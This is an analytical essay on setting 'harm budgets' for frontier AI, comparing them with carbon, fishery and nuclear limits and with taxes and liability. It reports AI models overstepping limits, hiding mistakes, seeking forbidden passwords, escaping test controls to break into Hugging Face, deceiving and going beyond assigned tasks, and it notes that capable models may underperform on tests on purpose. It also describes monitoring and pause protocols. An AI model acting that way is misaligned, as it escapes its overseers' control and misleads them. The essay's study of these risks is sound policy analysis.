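A company's new models have to share its harm budget with those already in use. Suppose a company has an annual budget of 500 units of harm, its current model uses 400, and a new one would use 250. It can release the new model at full scale only if it cuts use of the old one by more than a third or makes one of them safer. The budget gives the company a reason to retire old models, though users who depend on those models may resist.

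Dividing a budget among years raises the same question as carbon, namely whether the total should ever stop growing. A constant allowance of 500 harms a year reaches 5,000 after ten years and 10,000 after 20. If the allowance shrinks by 10% each year, the total is

500 + 450 + 405 + … = 500 ÷ 0.1 = 5,000,

however long the service runs. The yearly cut therefore sets a lifetime limit as well. It is also demanding for a growing business. If use rises by half each year, the company must reduce its harm per request by 40% a year to stay within the allowance.

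A yearly window suits harms that appear quickly. Koessler and colleagues point out that it fits the business calendar, but that a group might take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help. If the company counted only harm expected within 12 months, that help would use none of this year's budget, and the company might have withdrawn the model by the time of the attack. The company should instead deduct the expected harm in the year the model gives the help, whenever the attack might come.

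## What happens when the budget is spent

The chatbot in the earlier example uses up its budget of 500 serious harms on day 250 and would cause another 230 by the end of the year. An exhaustion rule could require anything from a public report to the withdrawal of the model.

Suppose a stricter filter would halve the harm rate, and medical questions account for 70% of the harm.

| Response on day 250 | What it stops | What continues | Serious harms in the last 115 days |
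|---|---|---|---|
| Report the problem | Nothing directly | All harm from the model | 230 |
| Tighten safeguards | Harm the new filter catches | Harm it misses | 115 |
| Switch off medical advice | Harm from medical answers | Other harm, and harm to people who needed advice | 69, plus harm from refusals |
| Freeze new releases | Harm that a new model or update would add | All harm from the current model | 230 |
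| Withdraw the model | All further use | Harm from whatever people use instead | 0 from this model |

The responses get more severe for the company from top to bottom, but a more severe response doesn't always reduce harm more. A freeze could block a product launch without preventing any of the 230 harms.

Once the budget is spent, only withdrawal keeps the total at 500, so milder responses have to start earlier. If harm falls in proportion to traffic, a company that acts on day 100 can make the remaining 300 units last the rest of the year by cutting traffic by 43%. If it waits until day 200, it has 100 units left and must cut traffic by 70%.

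### Reports, safeguards and freezes in practice

OpenAI adopted a reporting rule in September 2026, when it disclosed six incidents in which its models had hidden mistakes, looked for passwords they weren't allowed to use or uploaded files to the public internet. The rule sets a deadline of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These deadlines are an improvement, since the earliest incident was about 11 months old when OpenAI disclosed it. But complex cases involving third parties may take longer, and those third parties may most need a warning.

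OpenAI went further after models under test escaped their controls that summer and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

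Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to three teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A harm budget could do the same by counting a disputed harm against the allowance until the company shows that its model wasn't responsible.

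A release freeze like Google's can limit harm caused by changes, such as a faulty update, but not harm caused by ordinary use. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve its protections against unauthorised hacking. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if progress is not satisfactory by January. The delay does not reduce harm from the models customers already use.

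A release freeze also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had not released the model responsible. To stop harm during development, a developer has to halt training or testing. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to deploy. In August it was still holding back its largest planned run.

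These responses only work if the company can carry them out. A bill in the US Congress would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to a news report published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That would make an exhaustion rule enforceable for models on a company's own computers, but the bill wouldn't specify when to use that ability.

### What a company can undo

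In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it excessively flattering. It endorsed users' doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and on 28 April began a rollback that took about a day. The company later admitted that it had released the update even though some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, because other tests and a trial with users looked good.

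The reversal was quick because OpenAI could restore the previous version, so users still had a working chatbot. But it could not take back advice that people had already followed. Under a harm budget, withdrawing a model stops it from using up more of the budget but doesn't restore what it has already used.

A developer cannot reverse the release of open weights. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed releasing an open-weight model to do more safety testing. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led the project, said, "This one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model that August.

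Because nobody can recall open weights, a developer has to subtract all the harm it expects them to cause from its budget before release. Suppose a company has 150 serious harms left in its budget. It could run a model on its own computers if it expected the model to cause 100 a year, but it could not release open weights that it expected to cause 200 over their lifetime.

Suppose the true harm is twice the estimate in both cases. The company could withdraw the model it runs on its own computers after nine months, when it had used the 150 units. The open-weight model would cause 400 serious harms whatever the company did. An irreversible release therefore needs a margin for error on top of the full charge. A developer could improve its estimate by first running the model on its own computers for a few months, though that would reveal little about what people will do after removing the safeguards.

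### The costs of stopping

Italy provides some of the best evidence on what happens when people suddenly lose a chatbot. ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks from 31 March 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools to bypass internet blocks.

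The loss was large but brief, perhaps partly because people got around the block. A suspension today could do more damage, because many more people and companies depend on these models for their work. Some users also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained so much that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. The complaints show how hard it can be to keep a popular model switched off, though they don't show that losing GPT-4o harmed the users.

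For developers, the evidence is mixed. OpenAI admitted that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of its six-week delay, which suggests investors did not see a short delay as a serious loss. They might react very differently if Anthropic withdrew a model that was already earning money.

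Stopping a model also takes it away from people who use it for protection. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI has given cyber defenders a valuable but possibly temporary advantage in finding and fixing security flaws. If so, suspending a model would immediately hurt the defenders who use it, but not attackers who use open-weight models. The argument is plausible, but OpenAI sells such tools, and there is no good measurement of how much protection would be lost. A company could limit the loss by keeping the model available to vetted defenders. OpenAI similarly gave safety and alignment research priority in August when moving to its more secure systems.

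Users may also switch to a less safe model. If the company in the example suspends its chatbot and 60% of the requests go to a model with twice the harm rate, that model will cause an extra 2.4 harms a day, or 276 over the last 115 days. The suspension would cause 46 more harms than it prevents. If half the requests moved, it would cause as many harms as it prevents. The company would still count only 500 harms, because the extra ones would come from a competitor's model.

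The Italian study shows that people look for ways around a block, but it did not measure harm. As with Hawaii's fishery closures, the argument depends on how many users switch and how dangerous the alternative is. A budget that covers all the main competitors would reduce the problem but would not cover open-weight models that people already have.

### Exceptions, borrowing and revision

These costs give companies and their customers good reasons to ask for more room when a budget runs out. The table applies the four main ways of granting it to the chatbot company, which would otherwise cause 730 serious harms a year.

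| Way of continuing | Harms allowed in year 1 | Harms allowed in year 2 | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | – |
| Emergency exception of 50 | 550 | 500 | Outside approval and an expiry date |
| Borrowing 230 from next year | 730 | 270 | A small cap and compulsory repayment |
| Renewal whenever the budget runs out | 730 | 730 | Fixed renewal dates |
| Raising the limit to 730 | 730 | 730 | New evidence, and a delay before the change |

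An emergency exception makes sense when stopping would do more harm than continuing, for instance if hospitals relied on the chatbot during an epidemic. Lost revenue does not justify one. Someone outside the company should grant the exception, and the company should record the extra harm separately, as in the Max Planck design. A backstop like the 30-day limit on nuclear repairs could cap all exceptions combined.

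A company that keeps borrowing eventually cannot repay the harm, even though the requirement to repay makes borrowing look stricter. After borrowing 230 units in the first year, the company has 270 left for the second, enough for 135 days. To stay open all year, it would have to borrow another 460, leaving 40 for the third year. It would then need 690 more, which exceeds the entire budget for the fourth.

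Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 lets the government borrow from the next five-year carbon budget, but no more than 1% of it. The budget for 2028–2032 is 1,725 million tonnes, so the government can move at most about 17 million tonnes into 2023–2027. It must first take advice from the independent Climate Change Committee and consult the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under the same 1% rule, the chatbot company could borrow five units, enough for two and a half days.

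If Britain exceeds a carbon budget, the government must tell Parliament how it will make up for the excess in later periods. The government may change a budget only after taking advice, and only if the facts behind the original decision have changed significantly. These rules make it awkward to abandon a limit quietly, but they don't require any activity to stop when a budget runs out. An AI company's budget would need both a rule against easy revision and a rule for what happens when it is spent.

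If a budget renews on a fixed date, the company should carry any overspend into the next window, as it would with harms discovered late. Renewing the budget whenever it runs out removes the limit.

Revising the limit is harder to judge, because sometimes the old figure is wrong. American regulators removed the loggerhead turtle limit when Hawaii's fleet was about to reach it, but they had new evidence that the population was growing. One safeguard is to apply a higher limit only from the next window, so that a company gains no immediate benefit from requesting one as its current budget runs out. The regulator could still lower a limit at once if new evidence showed that the harm was worse than expected.

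### What developers have promised

AI companies' safety policies don't set harm budgets, but many specify what the company will do when a model reaches a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 policies. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

Anthropic's original policy, published in September 2023, contained one of the clearest promises, a commitment to pause training temporarily if "our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures" (quoted in PC Gamer). On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment (Anthropic, 2026). Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a safety roadmap, regular risk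 reports and outside review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that no company's safety commitments were worth much. Anthropic's reason for the change has some merit, since a company that stops alone may lose its customers to less careful rivals. But competition was already foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to stop is of little use if the company can drop it when stopping becomes expensive.

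Anthropic published four more versions between April and July 2026, each with the changes marked. Frequent revisions don't necessarily weaken the company's promises, and outsiders can check the marked changes to see whether they do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also keeps old safety goals public after the company completes or significantly changes them. Such records make it easier to notice when a company weakens a promise, but they don't prevent it from doing so.

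Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model with "High" dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must be in place even during development. But the company's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, former safety researcher Steven Adler welcomed the update overall but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, according to Fortune (2025).

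In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had just found that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached Critical, the highest threshold, for hacking. A company has the most to gain from looser rules at that point, but OpenAI was also adding safeguards and delaying its own research. By 1 September it had confirmed that Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out stronger safeguards for releasing the model rather than ruling out its release.

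Meta's wording has changed too. METR quotes an earlier policy under which Meta would "stop development" if a model reached its critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. In the equivalent sentence of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta commits only to carrying out the measures in an accompanying table. This doesn't prove Meta gave up the earlier commitment, because the new version also says Meta would develop or deploy such a model once its safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated".

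California's frontier AI law gives these documents some legal force by requiring large developers to follow their own published policies. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But it doesn't need permission for the change, so it could raise its own limit before reaching it.

Companies' actions haven't closely matched their promises. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Three months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, although it had dropped its original commitment to pause. A company can evidently pause without a binding promise, but outsiders can't rely on one to do so.

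### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back.

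This is good evidence that a quality standard alone, without a harm budget, can stop a release. OpenAI didn't need to estimate how many people the model would hurt or add the result to the harm from its other products. It also acted before any customer had used the model, whereas OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update only after the public had used the update for days.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably easier for OpenAI because it had other new models to sell. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, Gangwar (2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company with no recent model would have had more to lose by cancelling. OpenAI was also judging its own product against its own standard.

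The standard, like any threshold for a single release, also excluded harm from OpenAI's other models. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not limit the harm from GPT-6 Astra, which remained in use.

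## The case for and against explicit budgets for frontier AI

The argument for giving frontier AI an explicit harm budget rests on five premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. Harm from deployment accumulates. This is simple arithmetic for any service that keeps running with a harm rate above zero.
2. Checks on single releases do not limit the total. Jackson and Smith's skiers make the point in principle, and 50 simulated purchasing agents overspent in every run although each order passed its own check.
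3. Someone can estimate the charges well enough. Companies can do this for lost money and for frequent, visible errors, but nobody can yet do it for catastrophes.
4. A legitimate body can set the size. Regulators have done so for turtles and pesticides, but for AI the available methods give answers that differ by a factor of up to 3 billion.
5. Companies will obey the exhaustion rule. Hawaii's swordfish boats did, with an observer on every trip, but AI companies have rewritten their own commitments.

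If all five hold, a budget would keep total harm at or below a chosen level. Critics can accept that and still object that nobody should choose a level above zero, or that a different rule would work better.

### Permission to injure

A budget of 500 serious harms looks like permission to injure 500 people without their consent. Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that people have a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks what can override that right.

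Risk analysts usually require total benefits to outweigh total risks. Hansson objects that this lets gains to some people justify harm to others. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas outside, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so under the usual rule the manager should send in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to put one individual at such high risk. A budget measured in expected deaths has the same problem, because releasing the gas would use up about 11 times as much of the budget as sending in the repairman.

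Requiring everyone's consent would be too restrictive. People could veto one another's cars and coal fires, which Hansson says would create "a society of stalemates". *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to avoid this. One is to set a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's right. The other is to accept that the right is not absolute, which leaves room for compensation. Hansson doubts that a theory of rights can supply the threshold. If stealing even a pin violates someone's rights, it is hard to say why a small probability of serious harm does not.

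Hansson's own solution is to let people trade risks. For example, a driver accepts the risk from other people's driving because they accept the risk from hers. She may also live near a factory whose products she never buys, while someone else lives near the factory that supplies her. But such a system could leave workers who do all the dangerous jobs only slightly better off. Hansson therefore requires the system to be fair, as well as to benefit each person it exposes to risk.

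The chatbot with a budget of 500 would pass this test for some people and fail it for others. Regular users probably gain from the service, but a scam victim who has never used it may gain nothing. The speakers of one language who suffered 400 of the 500 harms did not get a fair deal either. Separate limits for each group would help, as would compensation. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) asks what society owes people who, through no fault of their own, suffer severe harm from risky but highly beneficial activities. Whatever the answer, victims should be able to sue even if the company is within its budget, because otherwise the budget would be a licence to harm.

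Supporters can reply that the chatbot would still cause 730 serious harms a year without a budget. Developers already set an implicit tolerance for harm, and Campos and colleagues warn that risk can keep rising if nobody defines a limit.

This is a good answer to the charge that a budget creates permission to harm, but it doesn't show that a company may choose the size of the budget. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, argues that the acceptable failure rate must come from public deliberation, not from the developer. For one of the developers they assessed, Stelling and colleagues found no evidence that it had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable.

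In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) accepts that giving every person a veto would halt technological progress. But he argues that AI companies still need democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

### When a limit becomes a target

A company with 100 units left in December might see them as room for a risky new feature. But evidence from pollution control suggests that companies don't always use up what a limit allows. American pulp and paper mills have discharged only about half the organic waste their permits allowed. Shimshack and Ward (2008) found that stricter enforcement through fines led many plants already below their limits to cut discharges further. Regulators and plant managers say that plants leave room for an unexpectedly large discharge, although the EPA notes that this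 explanation has rarely been tested empirically.

An AI company would have a similar reason for caution, because it cannot control exactly how many harms occur. If harms are independent, a company that wants a 97.5% chance of staying within a budget of 500 must aim for about 458 harms, and one with a budget of 10 must aim for about 5.5. But it will leave this margin only if running out would hurt the company, and it needs less of a margin as the end of the window approaches.

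Regulators can also require companies to go below the limit, as Britain's ALARP duty does. A similar American rule, ALARA, has long required nuclear plants to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even within the legal limits. The American Institute of Physics explains that the rule follows from the assumption that cancer risk rises in direct proportion to dose, with no safe level, so even a dose within the limit does some harm. The same reasoning applies to a harm budget, because an injury within the budget hurts its victim as much as one that exceeds it.

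The United States is moving away from ALARA. The Department of Energy dropped it in January 2026, according to *DOE kills radiation safety standard* (Camacho, 2026). In July, the NRC (2026) proposed replacing it while keeping the existing dose limits for workers and the public. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that the proposal would also raise the dose limits for radioactive releases but let plants keep their current programmes.

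Supporters of the change deny that doses will "run up to the limits", as one quoted by Fortune (2026) put it. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, says that ALARA made regulation a "moving target". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that parts of the proposal could permit higher doses in some cases, though still below the overall cap. A rise in doses at plants that abandon ALARA would be good evidence that a harm budget also needs a duty to reduce harm further.

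### False precision

A harm budget that shows 400 of 500 units used looks like a measurement, even if half the charges are guesses. Collman, Rogero and Brewer accuse AI companies of a similar mistake in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the most recent of which dates from March 2025. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, but they speak only for themselves.

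Collman and colleagues compare AI development to crossing a minefield. The frameworks mostly cover how to avoid the mines that companies can detect, but do less to improve detection and almost nothing to allow for mines that nobody has found. Tests don't close this gap, because they show only the minimum a model can do, and a capable model may deliberately underperform. A budget based on those tests could therefore count too little harm against the most dangerous models.

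As a remedy, they want each company to estimate the total risk it creates, how well its safeguards work and how often its tests miss a danger, and to state how much risk it would still accept. Even a rough guess about unforeseen dangers would help, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance. They expect honest estimates to show that continued development is reckless. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to a budget that leaves out unknown risks, but it also supports making companies state a total.

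Rogero also co-wrote a proposal for making such estimates, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025). The paper starts from the methods used for nuclear plants but places each risk in a broad band, such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000", instead of giving a single figure.

Suppose a company may run at most a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and it has identified three risks.

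| Source of risk | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% to 100% |
| Biological weapons | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% to 10% |
| Sabotage by the model | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% to 1% |
| Total | About 1 in 9,000 | About 1 in 900 | 11% to 111% |

If the company has to use the highest estimates, it is over the limit and must reduce the risk of cyberattacks. But if it also puts the risk from unforeseen dangers at between one in 1,000 and one in 100, that risk alone would use between 100% and 1,000% of the limit. The company could not then get back within the limit by reducing the other three risks.

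Bands show the uncertainty but don't remove it. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can divide a power grid into parts with known failure rates but can't do this with a neural network, and that a model may find new ways to fail. Ziosi and colleagues add that few researchers have examined whether the usual methods of combining risks work for frontier AI. For catastrophes, a band wide enough to reflect the uncertainty may be too wide to guide a decision.

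### Zero tolerance for extinction

Some critics reject any allowance for human extinction. Collman and colleagues argue that developers of superintelligent AI would have to prevent every catastrophic error, "globally and indefinitely", and that preventing almost all of them would not be enough. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that governments are letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", and called this a "total dereliction of duty" (Fortune, 2026).

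Russell also gives a number in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He starts from a tolerable chance of a nuclear meltdown of one in 10 million a year and concludes that the limit for extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He says that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The article also reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 10%. Spread over a century, that is about one in 1,000 a year, which exceeds Russell's limits by the same factor.

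Häggström explains why the limit cannot be exactly zero. Even crossing a street has a tiny chance of leading to global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. He would not object to an AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. A one-in-a-million chance is much harder to accept, because with 8 billion people alive it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. By the same calculation, Russell's limits allow 8 to 80 expected deaths a year.

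Others would accept far more risk. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release, because 35 independent risks of 2% would make extinction more likely than not. Anyone who accepts 2% overall therefore needs a budget that covers every release by every company.

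A budget of one in a billion would effectively ban superintelligent systems today, because no developer can show that one would be that safe. Experience alone could never show it, since humanity would have to survive for about 300 million years just to rule out a yearly risk above one in 100 million with 95% confidence. The evidence would have to come from theory, and Wisakanto and colleagues expect provable assurances to be the most dependable.

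If someone found such a proof, a budget would let development go ahead, while a permanent ban would not. A company could also satisfy a tiny budget on paper with an estimate that nobody can check, and Collman and colleagues argue that AI companies are under intense pressure to understate their risks. A tiny budget is as protective as a ban only if the developer must prove to an independent body that it has met the limit, and that body can refuse approval.

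### Prices and quantities

Many economists would rather charge companies for the harm they cause than limit it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman worked out when each approach is better. If a regulator knew every cost and benefit, it could get the same result with either a charge or a limit. The choice matters because the regulator doesn't know what it will cost companies to prevent harm.

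Suppose a regulator thinks 500 serious harms a year is the right level for the chatbot, because it estimates that preventing one more at that level would cost $10 million and avoid $10 million of damage. It can set a budget of 500 harms or charge $10 million per harm. But the true cost of preventing one more is equally likely to be $8 million or $12 million at that level, and each additional harm prevented costs $20,000 more than the last.

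Under the budget, the company causes 500 harms whether prevention is cheap or expensive. Under the price, it prevents every harm that costs less than $10 million to prevent, so it causes 400 harms if prevention is cheap and 600 if it is expensive.

| Damage from each additional harm | Best number of harms | Average loss with the price | Average loss with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $10 million | 400 or 600 | $0 | $100 million |
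| Rises by $80,000 each time | 480 or 520 | $320 million | $20 million |

The losses are relative to what a fully informed regulator would achieve. When every harm does the same damage, the price works perfectly because the company prevents exactly the harms worth preventing. When damage rises steeply, the company's choice of 600 is far too high and its choice of 400 is wastefully low, so the budget does much better than the price.

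Weitzman's formula gives the same differences. The advantage of a price over a quantity is

σ² × (c − h) ÷ 2c²,

where σ is the typical error in the regulator's estimate of the cost of prevention ($2 million here), c is how fast that cost rises with each additional harm prevented, and h is how fast the damage rises with each additional harm caused. A fixed price is better when c is larger than h, and a budget is better when h is larger.

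Weitzman's analysis favours a price rather than a budget for the harms that are easiest to count, such as deaths from dosing errors, because the 600th death is as bad as the first. Newell and Pizer reached a similar conclusion about greenhouse gases in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, where they found that a price would bring several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit. A budget suits harms that get much worse as they accumulate, such as cyberattacks that hospitals can cope with one at a time but not all at once.

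Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that a price can work better than a fixed limit even then, because the regulator can charge different amounts for different harms. In the second case, it could charge $10 million for the 500th harm and $80,000 more for each one after that. The company would then choose 480 or 520 harms, whichever was best in the circumstances. If the damage is uncertain, the charge should equal the expected damage. They also point out that a fixed limit works like a tax of zero up to the limit and an infinite tax beyond it. A company with a budget of 500 therefore pays nothing for the first 500 harms, which helps explain why critics call the budget a licence.

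Kaplow and Shavell's argument for taxes is convincing for harms with a known price, but much weaker for catastrophes. A tax on expected damage needs the same unreliable estimates as a budget. They suggest that regulators can improve a tax by watching how companies respond, but one mistake could be irreversible. Weitzman thought setting prices could go disastrously wrong in more situations than setting quantities could.

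Liability is a price that companies pay after harm occurs. In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed making AI developers pay for accidents even when they were not negligent, with extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. Suppose an accident does $10 million of damage, but the same failure had a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people. At $10 million a life, those deaths would have cost $100 billion, so the company would pay about $1 billion extra. This would give it a reason to prevent disasters that it could never pay for.

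Weil also proposed compulsory insurance, which would make developers pay for risk in advance. But insurers would need to estimate the risk too, and they usually limit how much they will pay out. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and in a smaller disaster the company would lose nothing more once the damage exceeded its insurance and assets.

### A mixed design

Regulators can use different rules for different harms. Kaplow and Shavell note that combining a fixed tax with a quantity limit can work better than either alone, a result Marc Roberts and Michael Spence published in 1976. The design that best answers the objections combines several rules according to how well people can estimate the harm.

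| Type of harm | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and countable | Wrong drug doses | A counted budget, plus a payment for every harm |
| Rare and severe, with a defensible estimate | Agents disabling a hospital's computers | A ceiling on expected harm, plus fixed backstops |
| Catastrophic, with no defensible estimate | Losing control of a superintelligent system | No allowance |

For frequent harms, requiring the company to pay each victim would compensate the victims and give the company a reason to prevent every harm, including those within the budget. The budget would still protect the public if the payment were too low or the company were rich enough to ignore it. A duty to take reasonable precautions would cover harms that are cheap to prevent, and separate limits for particular groups would protect them from harm that a low overall total might hide.

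For rare, severe harms, the company would count the highest estimate in the band against a ceiling shared by all its models. Backstops would apply regardless of the estimate, as the 30-day limit on nuclear repairs does. For example, an agent might never be allowed to control a hospital's main and backup systems at the same time.

Where no estimate of harm is defensible, an AI activity still needs limits even though it has no budget. After space agencies abandoned the Mars budget, they still had to clean their landers. AI regulators could likewise require fixed safeguards where experts agree that these would be enough, and forbid the activity where nobody knows what would be enough. An independent body would have to decide which rule applies, because a company could otherwise avoid a ban by producing a confident estimate.

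People who believe that nobody may impose a serious risk without consent would still reject the counted budget, even with compensation. Kaplow and Shavell's argument implies that a well-designed tax would make the fixed limit unnecessary. Collman and colleagues would probably say that the design relies on recognising dangerous systems in advance, and that a model might hide its abilities until it is too late. AI companies would object that a ban could stop their most valuable work while competitors in other countries carried on.
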